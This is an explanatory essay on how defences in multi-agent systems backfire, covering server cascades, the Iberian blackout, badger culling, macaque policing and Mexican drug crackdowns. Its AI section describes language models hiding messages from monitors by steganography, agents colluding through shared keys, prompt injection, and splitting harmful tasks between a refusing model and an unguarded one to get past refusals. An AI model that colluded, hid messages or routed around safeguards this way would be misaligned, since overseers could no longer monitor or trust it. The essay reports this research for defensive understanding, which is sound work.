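# How defences in multi-agent systems can cause harmful side effects

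## How a defence changes a system of interacting agents

A defence in a multi-agent system is a measure meant to reduce harm by removing, blocking, limiting, instructing or retraining some of the agents. The agents may be animals, people, Internet routers, trading programs or AI models. Because they affect one another, a measure aimed at one agent also changes the conditions for the others, which then adjust. Depending on how they adjust, the defence may work better than its designers expected, lose part of its benefit, move the harm elsewhere or leave the whole system worse off.

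Ecologists, criminologists, network engineers and economists have encountered the problem of defences causing harmful side effects, mostly under different names. AI researchers encountered it later, as AI models began to work in groups. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) traces the name of the field, multi-agent security, to a 2023 workshop.

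### Agents, systems and emergent behaviour

An agent, in the broad sense, is anything that chooses its actions in response to its surroundings. People are agents, and a safety switch that opens when the voltage gets too high is a borderline case. Computer scientists often use a narrower definition. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, uses Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 definition, which says that a software agent has autonomy, social ability, reactivity and "pro-activeness", meaning that it can take the initiative. Most recent AI agents are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) with access to tools such as a web browser or an e-mail account.

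Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when they affect one another through messages or a shared environment. For example, two traders who never speak still influence each other through the market price. In their definition for AI agents, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that the agents may hold private information, may pursue their own or delegated goals, and can adapt to what the others do. Adaptation makes defences hard to judge, because an adaptive agent may find a way around a rule that would keep blocking a fixed program.

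Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a group that arises from interaction and that nobody specified for any single agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give termites as an example. One termite may be unable to build a mound, but the colony builds one proficiently. They distinguish emergence from accumulation, in which the group only adds up what its members could already do. Campedelli notes that emergent patterns among AI agents may be difficult to detect, explain or control. A defence that removes or changes some agents can break up a useful pattern or set off a harmful one, and inspecting the agents one at a time may not reveal either danger.

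### The immediate effect and the response effect

A small piece of notation keeps the two parts of a defence's effect apart. Let Y be the amount of harm in the whole system over some period. It depends on d, which is 1 if the defence is in place and 0 if it is not, and on a, the behaviour of the agents. Write a₀ for the way the agents behave without the defence and a₁ for the way they behave once they have adjusted to it. The total change in harm is then

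Y(1, a₁) − Y(0, a₀).

Adding and subtracting the term Y(1, a₀) splits this into two:

[Y(1, a₀) − Y(0, a₀)] + [Y(1, a₁) − Y(1, a₀)].

The first bracket is the immediate effect, the change that the defence would cause if every other agent behaved as before. The second is the response effect, the further change that occurs because the agents adjust. Negative numbers mean less harm. Statisticians who work on causal mediation divide an effect into direct and indirect parts in the same way.

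The middle term, Y(1, a₀), is hard to measure because it is the harm when the defence exists and nobody has reacted to it, and outside a simulation that situation lasts a short time at best. An engineer who runs a new spam filter over last year's spam estimates only the first bracket, because last year's spammers wrote without knowledge of the filter. Comparing harm before and after the filter went live gives, at best, the sum of the two brackets but not the size of each. In that comparison, a filter that removes 40 units of harm and provokes 35 new ones looks much like a filter that removes little harm and provokes none, though the two need different repairs.

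Agents' responses to a defence can also be helpful. A burglar who sees a new lock may give up burglary, and harmless agents may take over the work of an agent that the defender has removed. Harmful responses can occur even when no agent is hostile.

### Four outcomes

Suppose harm is 100 without a defence and the immediate effect of the defence is −40. The table shows four possible outcomes. The numbers are invented.

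| Outcome | Immediate effect | Response effect | Harm with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cost in performance | −40 | 0 | 60, but the system does less useful work |
| Weakened benefit | −40 | +15 | 75 |
| Displacement (complete) | −40 | +40, in another place | 100 |
| Backfire | −40 | +60 | 120 |

A defence can reduce the useful work a system does without any agent changing its tactics, and this loss does not appear in Y. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested a defence against steganography, in which language models hide messages to one another inside ordinary-looking text. The defence rewords everything the models send. They tried it on ChatDev, a system in which several AI agents write software together, with 50 attempts at building five small programs, most of them games. Without rewording, 15 attempts passed and 16 failed outright. Simple rewording cut the passes to 4, and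 rewording that took account of the context cut them to 3, with 33 outright failures. Some of the hidden channels survived both kinds of rewording. Fifty attempts is a small sample, but a fall from 15 passes to 3 or 4 is too large to put down to luck.

A defence's benefit is weakened when agents recover some of what it took from them, but the defence is still worth having. In financial markets, for example, spoofers place deceptive orders to mislead other traders about demand. Wang and Wellman found in 2020 that a spoofer could adapt to evade a series of increasingly effective detectors, but the orders that escaped detection also misled other traders less. A defender who counted only the orders caught would have wrongly concluded that the detectors had failed.

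Displacement means that harm moves to another place, time, agent or method. To detect it, a defender must split Y into Y(here) + Y(elsewhere) and measure both. A defender with data only for "here" records the full −40 in the third row of the table and reports a success. Displacement describes where the harm is, while the other terms describe how much there is, so displacement and another term can apply to the same case. If 15 of the 40 units reappear elsewhere, displacement has weakened the benefit, and if 60 appear there, it has made the defence backfire.

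A defence backfires when total harm is higher with it than without it. For this to happen, either the other agents' reactions must add more harm than the defence immediately prevents, or the defence must do damage from the start. The second kind is easier to catch because it shows up even in tests where the other agents do not react.

### Five servers and a power grid

Agents with no ill intent can make a sensible defence backfire. Suppose five servers share the requests that arrive at a website. Each carries 85 requests a second and crashes if its load exceeds its capacity of 100. The operator disconnects one server, suspecting that an attacker has taken it over. The load balancer, the program that shares out the work, now divides the same total of 425 requests a second among four servers, which gives each about 106. All four are over the limit. When the first crashes, the remaining three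 get about 142 requests a second each. The next crash leaves two servers with more than 212 each, and when one of those fails, the last server gets all 425 and crashes too, which takes the site down.

The same decision is harmless when each server has 75 requests. The total is then 375, so the four remaining servers carry about 94 each and the site keeps running.

If n servers each carry a load L and the operator removes k of them, each remaining server carries nL/(n − k). This stays within the capacity C as long as L is no more than C(n − k)/n. With five servers of capacity 100, the limit is 80 for one removal and 60 for two. Removing one server therefore overloads the others if each was carrying 85 but not if each was carrying 75, although every server works normally at both loads before the removal.

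To apply the decomposition, we measure harm as the number of requests per second that get a corrupted answer or no answer, and we assume that the suspect server corrupts everything it handles. The last column adds a third case, in which servers at their limit turn away excess requests instead of crashing.

| | Load 75 | Load 85, servers crash | Load 85, servers turn away excess |
|---|---|---|---|
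| No defence, Y(0, a₀) | 75 | 85 | 85 |
| Server removed, no response, Y(1, a₀) | 75 | 85 | 85 |
| Server removed, after response, Y(1, a₁) | 0 | 425 | 25 |
| Immediate effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response effect | −75 | +340 | −60 |
| Total change | −75 | +340 | −60 |

Removing the suspected server has no immediate effect in any of these cases, because requests that used to get a corrupted answer now get none. (An operator who thinks a corrupted answer is worse than a missing one would see some immediate benefit.) The rest of the effect comes from the other servers taking over the removed server's work. Whether this saves the site or brings it down depends on how much spare capacity they have and what they do when it runs out. If the removed server was in fact harmless, removing it changes nothing at a load of 75. At a load of 85, with servers that crash when overloaded, it takes the site from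 no harm to a complete outage.

The electricity grid of Spain and Portugal failed through a related mechanism on 28 April 2025. Generators have protection that disconnects them when the voltage passes a set limit, to prevent damage to the equipment. Some of those generators were also holding the grid's voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so each one that disconnected left the voltage higher for the rest. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides from the association of Europe's grid operators, puts the main losses at 355 megawatts at 12:32:57, 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts one second later. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when a grid is short of power, started in Spain and Portugal but could not stop a collapse that began with too much voltage. Here too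 there was little margin. Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* explains that the Spanish 400-kilovolt grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators could switch off at 435 or 440. Many protection settings also broke the rules or did not suit the system. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors besides the disconnections, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations indicate that larger margins of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Power returned to the whole of Portugal after about twelve hours and to Spain after almost sixteen.

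### What research on multi-agent security adds

The servers and the generators each worked as designed. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make this point about AI more generally, calling security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional" because agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They give several reasons. Agents know different things, networks amplify small disturbances, groups acquire abilities and aims of their own, and attackers can exploit the shared memory or environment that lets agents cooperate.

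Hammond and colleagues' best evidence is a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, which paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Many harmful tasks can be split into difficult parts that look innocent and easy parts that are plainly harmful, so an attacker can send the difficult parts to the stronger model and the harmful parts to the weaker one. When the task was to generate vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the pair succeeded 43% of the time. This is displacement in the sense set out above, because the stronger model still refused harmful requests but the harm moved to a combination of models that its refusals did not cover. Hammond and colleagues class the result as accumulation, not emergent behaviour, which suggests that a system can be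 unsafe in this way without anything very mysterious happening inside it.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe two kinds of trade-off that follow. The first is between security and utility, as in the rewording experiment. Suspicion can also create this trade-off. If an agent must treat each teammate as a possible traitor, its best reply may be to stop cooperating, and the defence then destroys the cooperation it was meant to protect. The size of the trade-off varies a good deal, and a well-designed defence can make it small. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, guards an AI agent against prompt injection, the hiding of hostile instructions in material that the agent reads. One model plans the task and receives only the user's request, a second model reads the untrusted material but cannot use any tools, and a separate program checks every action against a set of rules. In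 a standard test called AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks, and the agent did about as well at ordinary tasks as it did without CaMeL. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that giving a whole network of agents the same protection is still an open problem.

The second trade-off is between preventing impersonation and preventing secret collusion. Several proposals for governing AI agents would give them cryptographic keys, so that each agent can prove who it is and investigators can trace what it did. The same keys would let colluding agents agree on a secret code without anyone noticing, and then check that a hidden message came from a partner. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that security mechanisms "frequently" create or worsen another problem in this way, though they do not count how often.

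The Iberian grid offers a physical parallel, in which a remedy for one instability left the grid with less protection against another. Before the collapse, French and Spanish operators took measures to damp oscillations, which are slow swings of power across the network. The measures worked, but according to ENTSO-E they also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. While the oscillations lasted, the voltage at times fell so low that the operators had to disconnect shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. These had to be reconnected manually. When the voltage later began to rise uncontrollably, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to add the rest.

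In an epilogue on the long-term future, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that systems of many agents may be most capable in a state between order and disorder, and that defences that disregard this balance "may themselves trigger adverse emergent behaviors", pushing the network into chaos or rigidity. They call the epilogue a tentative vision. It rests on older theoretical work about complex systems, not on experiments that added a defence to a group of AI agents and observed such a shift. The claim is better read as a hypothesis that such experiments could test.

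Hammond and colleagues describe network effects, in which a minor change in some agents, or in the connections between them, alters the behaviour of the whole group. A component may work as intended locally and still contribute to harm globally. In one of their experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, each time in a different style. Before the first rewrite, the model could answer about 96% of a set of factual questions from the text of the articles. By the eighth, it could answer fewer than 60%. A reviewer who looked at any one rewrite would have seen only a modest loss.

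The same researchers expect many AI agents to run on a small number of underlying models. Agents that share a model are likely to share its weaknesses and to react to a defence in the same way at the same moment. Copies of one trading program, for example, may not spread their reactions out as traders with different habits do. An update to a popular model could also unintentionally connect or disconnect a vast number of other agents, which would be the five-server problem on a much larger scale.

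Their other relevant heading is destabilising dynamics, which covers feedback loops, endless cycles, chaos and abrupt shifts from one pattern of behaviour to another. These matter because the decomposition treats a₁ as a settled state, and adaptive agents do not always settle. Q-learning, a standard learning method, is guaranteed under modest conditions to find the best strategy when one agent uses it alone. When several agents with partly conflicting interests use it together, their strategies can cycle indefinitely. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. The rules are therefore a kind of defence against dishonest bidding. Paes Leme and colleagues showed in 2024 that automated bidders which learn as they go can still fail to settle on bidding their true values, in which case that protection is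 lost. Where behaviour keeps changing like this, Y(1, a₁) has no single value, so accurate measurements from the first week and the third month may give different answers about whether the defence works.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to present AI systems. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that most of the work on unstable dynamics used small, abstract games and simple learning programs, and that they knew of no chaotic behaviour in the most advanced AI systems of the time. For systems where instability would be dangerous, they suggested enforcing a pause or a return to earlier strategies whenever behaviour crosses a set threshold. Such a rule is also a defence, and agents that know the threshold can change what they do as the system approaches it.

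## Killing badgers to control tuberculosis in cattle

From the 1970s until the mid-2020s, with interruptions, the authorities in Britain tried to reduce tuberculosis in cattle by killing wild badgers. A large field trial found that widespread culling reduced outbreaks in cattle inside the culled areas but increased them on the surrounding land, while small local culls seemed only to increase outbreaks. Statisticians still dispute some of these findings. Few other defences have been tested as thoroughly. The researchers compared culled areas with similar unculled ones and counted outbreaks on both sides of the boundary.

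Bovine tuberculosis is caused by the bacterium *Mycobacterium bovis*, which infects cattle, badgers, people and other mammals. In 1934, when the disease killed about 2,000 people a year, an inquiry reported that 40% of Britain's dairy cattle had it. Pasteurised milk and the slaughter of cattle that react to a skin test have since removed most of the danger to people. *Bovine TB strategy review update* (Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues, 2025), the latest official review of the evidence, estimates that the disease still costs taxpayers in England about £100 million a year and farmers probably £75 million.

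Infection persisted in some regions despite the testing, and badgers were suspected of infecting cattle after scientists found the bacterium in a badger in 1971. The government reasoned about the immediate effect of killing badgers, expecting it to leave fewer infectious animals near cattle. Between 1975 and 1997 it killed more than 20,000 badgers under a series of policies, but nobody compared any of these policies with doing nothing. In south-west Britain the share of herds with the disease rose from 0.75% in 1986 to 2.61% in 1996 while culling continued. That rise alone does not show that culling failed, because Northern Ireland had a similar rise without culling.

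### The Randomised Badger Culling Trial

A review led by the zoologist John Krebs recommended a proper experiment in 1997, and the Randomised Badger Culling Trial ran from 1998 to 2005 at a cost of about £49 million. *Impacts of widespread badger culling on cattle tuberculosis* (Donnelly, Wei and colleagues, 2007) describes how the researchers chose thirty areas of about 100 square kilometres each, in places where cattle tuberculosis was common, and grouped them into ten matched sets of three. In each set, one area had proactive culling, one had reactive culling and one had none. The researchers assigned these treatments at random, except in one set where security concerns determined the choice.

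Proactive culling meant trapping and shooting badgers across the whole area about once a year. Reactive culling was a single local operation around farms with a recent outbreak, and covered 5.3 square kilometres on average. Staff could set traps only where the landholder agreed, which ruled out about 30% of the land in the proactive areas. They tried to catch the badgers living on that land by trapping around its edges, but some survived even the most thorough culls.

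The main measure of harm was the number of confirmed herd breakdowns. A breakdown occurs when at least one animal in a herd shows signs of infection, and it is confirmed if vets then find the typical lesions in a carcass or grow the bacterium from it.

The first results came from the reactive areas, which by August 2003 had had 27% more confirmed breakdowns than the unculled areas (95% confidence interval 4.8% to 53%). A more cautious interval, which allowed for extra variation between areas, ran from a 2% fall to a 65% rise. All nine areas where reactive culling had begun had more breakdowns than the statistical model predicted without culling. But two of the nine had their first reactive cull only in 2003, which left little time for it to cause infections in cattle and for tests to detect them, so part of the excess there may have had another cause. Reactive culling stopped in November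 2003. Vial and Donnelly, in *Localized reactive badger culling increases risk of bovine tuberculosis*, later used a different method on 1,208 herds, comparing those that had suffered a breakdown with those that had not, and again found a higher risk near reactive culls.

Donnelly, Woodroffe and colleagues (2006), in *Positive and negative effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle*, reported about 19% fewer confirmed breakdowns inside proactively culled areas and about 29% more on land up to 2 kilometres outside. In the 2007 analysis, which used more data, the estimated fall inside was 23.2% (12.4% to 32.7%) and the estimated rise outside was 24.5%. The interval for the change outside ran from a 0.6% fall to a 56% rise, so the evidence for harm there was weaker than the evidence for benefit inside.

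Donnelly and colleagues turned the 2007 percentages into numbers of outbreaks. They imagined ten circular culls of 100 square kilometres, each lasting five years, in country with 1.25 herds per square kilometre and 8 confirmed outbreaks a year per 100 herds. Culling would prevent 116 outbreaks inside the circles and cause 102 around them, a net reduction of 14, though the true figure could easily be zero. A government with data only from the culled land would have reported a reduction of 116.

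### How the surviving badgers may spread infection

Badgers live in social groups, each with its own territory. The usual explanation for the harm outside the culled areas is that killing some badgers disrupts these groups and territories, an effect known as perturbation. Territories become empty or thinly occupied, the survivors and their neighbours travel further, and infected animals meet badgers and cattle they would not otherwise have met.

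There is good evidence that badgers move more after culling. During the trial, the proportion of badgers caught near the edges of the proactive areas grew from one cull to the next, probably because animals were moving in from outside. *Effect of culling on individual badger Meles meles behaviour* (Ham, Donnelly and colleagues, 2019) found that badgers fitted with GPS collars ranged more widely in culled areas. *A systemic approach to assess the potential and risks of wildlife culling*, a review of culling as a means of disease control, reports that the territories of different groups also overlapped more after culls, and that the disturbance could last up to eight years.

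In the trial, the share of badgers carrying the bacterium rose over successive culls, most sharply near the boundary. Donnelly and colleagues report that this happened only where badgers could walk in from neighbouring land. Where coast, large rivers or motorways formed much of the boundary, repeated culling did not raise the infection rate. Staff killed badgers in both kinds of area, so the killing alone cannot explain the difference. However, the barriers were not assigned at random, and areas with them may differ in other ways.

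An invented example shows why the same response could leave culled land better off and its surroundings worse off. Suppose 100 badgers live in an area and 10 are infected. A cull kills 70, and disruption raises the infection rate among the rest from 10% to 20%. That leaves 6 infected badgers, which is an improvement unless each one spreads much more disease than before. The cull kills no badgers just outside the boundary, so if disruption raises the infection rate there too, the number of infected badgers rises.

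The last step, from badgers to cattle, is the least certain. Badgers do infect cattle. Godfray and colleagues describe a study of 1,442 bacterial genomes collected during the trial in south-west England, in which infection passed from badgers to cattle about twice as often as the other way, although most transmission took place within each species. This does not show that badgers infect more cattle when they roam more. *Comparing Badger (Meles meles) Management Strategies for Reducing Tuberculosis Incidence in Cattle*, a modelling study, says that the precise mechanism is unknown. The modellers assumed that disruption reached two territories beyond the boundary and made contact between neighbouring groups as close as contact within a group, because those assumptions matched what had happened in the trial. Disruption may also stress badgers, weakening their immune systems and making infected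 ones more infectious.

If disruption is the cause, removing very few badgers should do less harm. A project in County Down, Northern Ireland, tested this between 2014 and 2018. Staff trapped badgers across 100 square kilometres, killed those that tested positive and vaccinated the rest. Infection among the badgers fell from 14% to 2%, and their home ranges did not change significantly in size. *Assessing the impact of a test and vaccinate or remove badger intervention* found no sign of extra cattle disease in the surrounding 2 kilometres, but the study was too small to rule it out. A change in the badgers' behaviour might also have had little effect on herds, because most infection in the district passed between cattle.

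### Why the size of a cull matters

Under this explanation, the benefit of a cull grows with the area inside its boundary, while the harm occurs in a strip just outside. A larger culling area has less edge relative to its size, so a small cull can cause more tuberculosis than it prevents even if a large one reduces the disease overall.

Take a circular cull of radius r kilometres that reduces breakdowns inside by a fraction b and raises them by a fraction h in a ring 2 kilometres wide. The culled area is πr². The ring covers π(r + 2)² − πr², which simplifies to 4π(r + 1). If herds are evenly spread and all face the same risk to begin with, benefit and harm cancel when

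br² = 4h(r + 1).

With the 2006 estimates, b = 0.19 and h = 0.29, the solution is a radius of about 7 kilometres, an area of roughly 150 square kilometres. At the herd density and disease rate in the earlier example, there is one breakdown a year for every 10 square kilometres. A cull with a radius of 3 kilometres would prevent about 0.5 breakdowns a year and cause about 1.5. A cull with a radius of 15 kilometres would prevent about 13 a year and cause about 6.

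The break-even point is sensitive to the estimates. The 2007 analysis used two databases of farm locations, which give quite different break-even points. One was national, and the other was set up for the trial and did not list all the farms on neighbouring land.

| Estimates | Change inside | Change within 2 km outside | Break-even radius | Break-even area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 analysis | −19% | +29% | 7.0 km | 153 km² |
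| 2007, national database | −23.2% | +24.5% | 5.1 km | 80 km² |
| 2007, trial database | −17.4% | +35.3% | 9.0 km | 255 km² |

The calculation also assumes that both percentages stay the same regardless of cull size, that the harm is uniform across the ring and stops at 2 kilometres, and that badgers can cross the boundary everywhere. A long or ragged area has more edge than a circle of the same size, so it would need to be larger for the benefit to offset the harm. An area bounded partly by the sea could be smaller. Donnelly and colleagues found signs that the benefit was greater deeper inside the culled areas. If so, large culls do better than the formula predicts and small ones do worse. Herds within half a kilometre outside the boundary also seemed to benefit, probably because staff had trapped badgers just beyond it. The harm appeared between 0.5 and 2 kilometres out.

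The duration of culling matters as much as the size of the area culled. Between the first and second culls, breakdowns were only 7% lower inside the culled area and 47% higher outside it. If those figures held permanently, a circular cull would have to cover about 2,300 square kilometres to prevent as many breakdowns as it caused. The benefit then tended to grow with each annual cull and the harm to shrink, although neither trend was statistically conclusive. After the fourth cull, there was an estimated net benefit in every version of the analysis. Jenkins, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2010), in *The Duration of the Effects of Repeated Widespread Badger Culling*, followed the herds after the culling ended. The harm outside disappeared, but within three years the benefit inside was no longer detectable either. A cull that stopped after a year or two could therefore have caused most of the harm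 and achieved little of the benefit.

### The dispute over the trial's statistics

Torgerson and colleagues (2024), in *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle*, reanalysed the proactive results and concluded that culling had no effect. Much of the disagreement is about how to allow for the number of herds in each area. More herds mean more breakdowns, other things being equal, and the paired areas did not always have similar numbers. The original model was, in outline,

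log(expected breakdowns) = set effect + β × culling + γ × log(herds) + δ × log(past breakdowns).

The quantity of interest is β, the effect of culling. Donnelly's team estimated γ from the data. Torgerson's team argued that breakdowns should be proportional to herds, which fixes γ at 1 and amounts to comparing rates instead of counts. Even a modest change like this can noticeably alter the other estimates, because the original model estimates ten set effects and three other coefficients from only twenty numbers, one for each of the ten culled and ten unculled areas.

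Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024), two of whom had worked on the trial, defended the original result in *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses*. Across a range of models, they estimated a 91.2% to 99.5% probability that culling had reduced breakdowns inside the culled areas. In a companion paper, Mills and colleagues found consistently high probabilities that culling had increased breakdowns on neighbouring land. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025), in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, replied that these analyses still used counts where they should have used rates, fitted too many terms to too few data, contained errors in the Bayesian calculations and left out unconfirmed breakdowns. The last objection is hard to settle because some unconfirmed breakdowns are false alarms and others are real infections that the post-mortem missed. Godfray and colleagues say it is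 still an open question which count is the better measure.

The official review took a middle position, concluding that the trial gives weaker evidence for a benefit than its first analyses suggested. Donnelly had sat on the panel that wrote the 2018 review but asked to stand down from the update, and the statistician Bernard Silverman took her place. The panel agreed with Torgerson's team that rates were the more natural measure, and argued that anyone who uses them should model the odds that a herd has a breakdown, which requires a different type of regression. Its own analysis using this method estimated a 17% reduction inside the culled areas, with an interval of 3% to 30%. This is close to the original 19% but less certain, since it is significant at the usual 5% level and the original was significant at the 0.5% level.

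Whether culling backfired depends largely on how much it reduced disease inside the cull boundary. If it raised disease outside the boundary without reducing it inside, no cull would be large enough for the benefit to offset the harm. If it had no effect in either place, there was no response to explain. Based on the panel's estimate, culling most likely had a modest benefit inside the boundary. The work of Mills and colleagues and the evidence on badger movement and infection support the claim that it raised disease outside, but the size of that increase is very uncertain.

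### The larger culls after 2013

England began culling again in 2013, this time with farmers' groups running the operations under licence. A licence at first required a cull area of at least 150 square kilometres, and this minimum was later reduced to 100. The standard licence lasted four years, and the aim was to leave no more than 30% of the original badgers alive. By July 2025 the groups had killed 247,278 badgers over almost 33,000 square kilometres.

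The harm the trial found outside the culling boundary did not reappear in the first two areas of industry-led culling. *Assessing effects from four years of industry-led badger culling in England* (Downs, Prosser and colleagues, 2019) compared culled areas with unculled ones that had similar risks. After four years, breakdowns had fallen by 51% to 62% in the Gloucestershire area and by 26% to 36% in the Somerset area. On the surrounding land, breakdowns fell in Gloucestershire and did not change significantly in Somerset. Results from Dorset after two years were inconclusive. Birch and colleagues later analysed all 52 areas licensed up to 2020 and estimated that confirmed breakdowns had fallen by 56%.

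These reductions are much larger than those in the trial, but culling was not the only cause. The culled areas were not chosen at random, and farmers there faced other new measures at the same time. The most important was a sensitive blood test, the interferon gamma test, which became compulsory in 2017 for herds with confirmed breakdowns in culled areas. Between 2017 and 2021 it led to the slaughter of about 19,580 infected cattle that might otherwise have passed the disease on, slightly more than routine skin tests found in the same period. Godfray and colleagues concluded that the whole package of measures clearly worked. They thought culling probably contributed, since breakdowns had begun to fall before the blood test became compulsory, but they could not say how much culling contributed. Outside the boundary, better control of the disease in cattle could likewise have hidden any harm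 from disturbed badgers.

Langton and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between culled and unculled parts of the high-risk region from 2013 to 2019, but their study has problems too. According to the review, they treated all culled land as one group, although in most years much of it was only in its first or second year of culling, when the trial too had found little benefit. New areas also tended to have a lot of disease when they joined the culled group, which made that group look worse.

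Culling has now ended. ShootingUK's *Badger cull ends* (2026) reported in August that Natural England, the licensing authority, would not renew the last licence. In November the government adopted a strategy to eradicate the disease by 2038 without a return to culling, according to FarmingUK's *New bovine TB strategy adopted as 20,000 cattle slaughtered in a year* (2026). The main replacement is vaccinating badgers, which does not change how they range. One model predicted that ten years of vaccination would cut herd breakdowns by 11%, compared with 18% for culling. It also predicted that vaccination would steadily reduce infection among badgers in the treated area and the land around it. On those figures, vaccination has a smaller benefit than culling but avoids the harmful response. There is still little evidence from cattle, and catching enough badgers to vaccinate is slow and expensive.

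### Removing the macaques that broke up fights

Removing animals can cause harm when survivors move into the vacated space, as the badger trial shows. It can also cause harm if the removed animal was doing something useful for the group. Jessica Flack and her colleagues studied this in 84 captive pigtailed macaques near Lawrenceville, Georgia. Three high-ranking males did much of the work of stopping fights, which the researchers call policing. They often stepped in without taking sides, and sometimes just walking up was enough.

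In *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005) studied a group of macaques in which three males policed fights. On randomly chosen days, once every two weeks between June and October 1998, they shut these males in the group's indoor housing for ten hours and watched the others outside. They compared 78 hours of observation without the three males with 156 hours when everyone was present. Without the males, aggression was more frequent and more intense, and the macaques bit one another more and groomed and played less. The share of conflicts followed by friendly contact fell from 25% to 17%. No other macaque took over the policing. The males had stopped or calmed fewer than a fifth of the group's fights, so their presence seems to have also deterred some fights from starting.

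Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, then examined who spent time with whom. Removing three males from a social network automatically shrinks it, because their links disappear. To allow for this, the researchers compared the network on the removal days with an artificial one made by deleting the three males from the records of ordinary days. The artificial network shows the group with the males gone and nobody reacting, which is the term Y(1, a₀) that is normally hard to measure. Any difference between the two networks is the response effect. The remaining macaques had fewer grooming and play partners than in the artificial network, and they chose partners whose number of connections was closer to their own.

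The researchers tested some of the other possible explanations. If the males' absence had set off a struggle for rank, subordinates should have challenged their superiors more often, but they did so less. When vets permanently removed a sick, low-ranking female who did no policing, the group did not become more aggressive or less friendly. However, she is a weak comparison because she differed from the three males in sex and rank as well as in her role. A powerful male who did not police would have been a better one. The study also covers only one captive group, whose 45 adults and subadults were all reacting to one another, so they are not 45 independent tests.

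The males' policing often involved threats or mild aggression. A keeper who wanted a calmer group and removed the animals that most often joined in fights might therefore have picked these three. Each absence lasted only ten hours, so the experiment could not show whether other macaques would eventually have learned to police, the group would have split or the fighting would have continued.

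## Crackdowns on drug trafficking in Mexico

Drug traffickers can plan their response to a crackdown, while badgers respond to a cull mainly by wandering. When Mexico's government began a campaign against traffickers at the end of 2006, some sent their drugs by other roads and others attacked rivals weakened by arrests. Killings increased most where the government cracked down and much less along the alternative routes, whereas the harm in the badger trial appeared outside the culled areas.

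President Felipe Calderón, of the conservative National Action Party (PAN), sent 6,500 federal troops against drug traffickers in his second week in office. By the end of his term in 2012, about 45,000 troops were taking part, and the campaign cost around $9 billion a year. More than 50,000 people died in drug-related violence between 2007 and 2012. Over 85% of this violence consisted of people in the drug trade killing one another.

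These figures alone do not show that the campaign caused the killings. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Gabriela Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) describes two rival explanations. Poiré and Martínez argued in 2011 that the government tended to send troops where gangs were already fighting. Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo found that drug seizures in Colombia had raised the price of cocaine, which gave Mexican gangs more reason to fight over smuggling routes. If they are right, some of the violence in Mexico was a side effect of Colombia's defence against drug trafficking.

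### Towns where the PAN narrowly won or lost

Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, used close mayoral elections to separate the effect of crackdowns from the reasons for them. Mexican mayors appoint the municipal police chief, whose officers know who is passing through town. PAN mayors were more likely than others to ask the PAN federal government for help against traffickers. Municipalities that vote heavily for the PAN differ from the rest in many ways, but when an election is very close, chance largely decides who wins.

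Dell therefore compared 70 municipalities where a PAN candidate won by five percentage points or less in 2007 or 2008 with 82 where one lost by as little. The two groups were alike on 25 characteristics, including income, population and distance from the United States. Their homicide rates had also been similar for 17 years. The statistical model, called a regression discontinuity, was in outline

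killings = α₀ + α₁ × PAN win + trend in the winning margin + error,

with a separate trend for wins and losses. The coefficient α₁ is the jump in killings at the point where a narrow loss becomes a narrow win.

The jump was 33 drug-related killings per 100,000 inhabitants a year over the mayor's three-year term, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 51. The rate of such killings rose to 5.5 times its pre-election level where the PAN narrowly won and doubled where it narrowly lost. The gap opened within three months of the new mayor taking office and was still there when the data ended, after the next mayors had taken over. Dell estimates from these ratios that crackdowns caused at least half of the recent increase in Mexico's homicides. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from 152 municipalities to the whole country. When she included PAN wins by any margin, the effect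 on drug-related killings was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

Nearly all of this increase must be a response effect. The official count covers only civilians killed by other civilians, and a separate database records deaths in clashes with the police or army, so the extra deaths cannot be traffickers shot by soldiers. The extra deaths were also concentrated near rival organisations. In municipalities that a major trafficking organisation controlled and that bordered a rival's territory, a narrow PAN win added about 31 killings per 100,000. In those that did not border a rival's territory, the estimate was 9 and not statistically significant. It was close to zero where there was only a local gang or no known drug trade. The most likely explanation is that crackdowns weakened the organisation in control and its neighbours tried to take its territory.

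Dell checked several other explanations. A change of ruling party might have upset arrangements between officials and traffickers, but a change of party made little difference in close contests between the two other main parties. Differences in corruption did not seem to explain the result either, though corruption is hard to measure. Calderón and colleagues object that the study has no direct measure of government action. Figures for troop and federal police deployments were secret, so the evidence that PAN mayors cracked down is indirect. Deaths in clashes between police and criminals rose after narrow PAN wins, and arrests of senior traffickers, though rare, were about twice as common.

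### Rerouting around a crackdown

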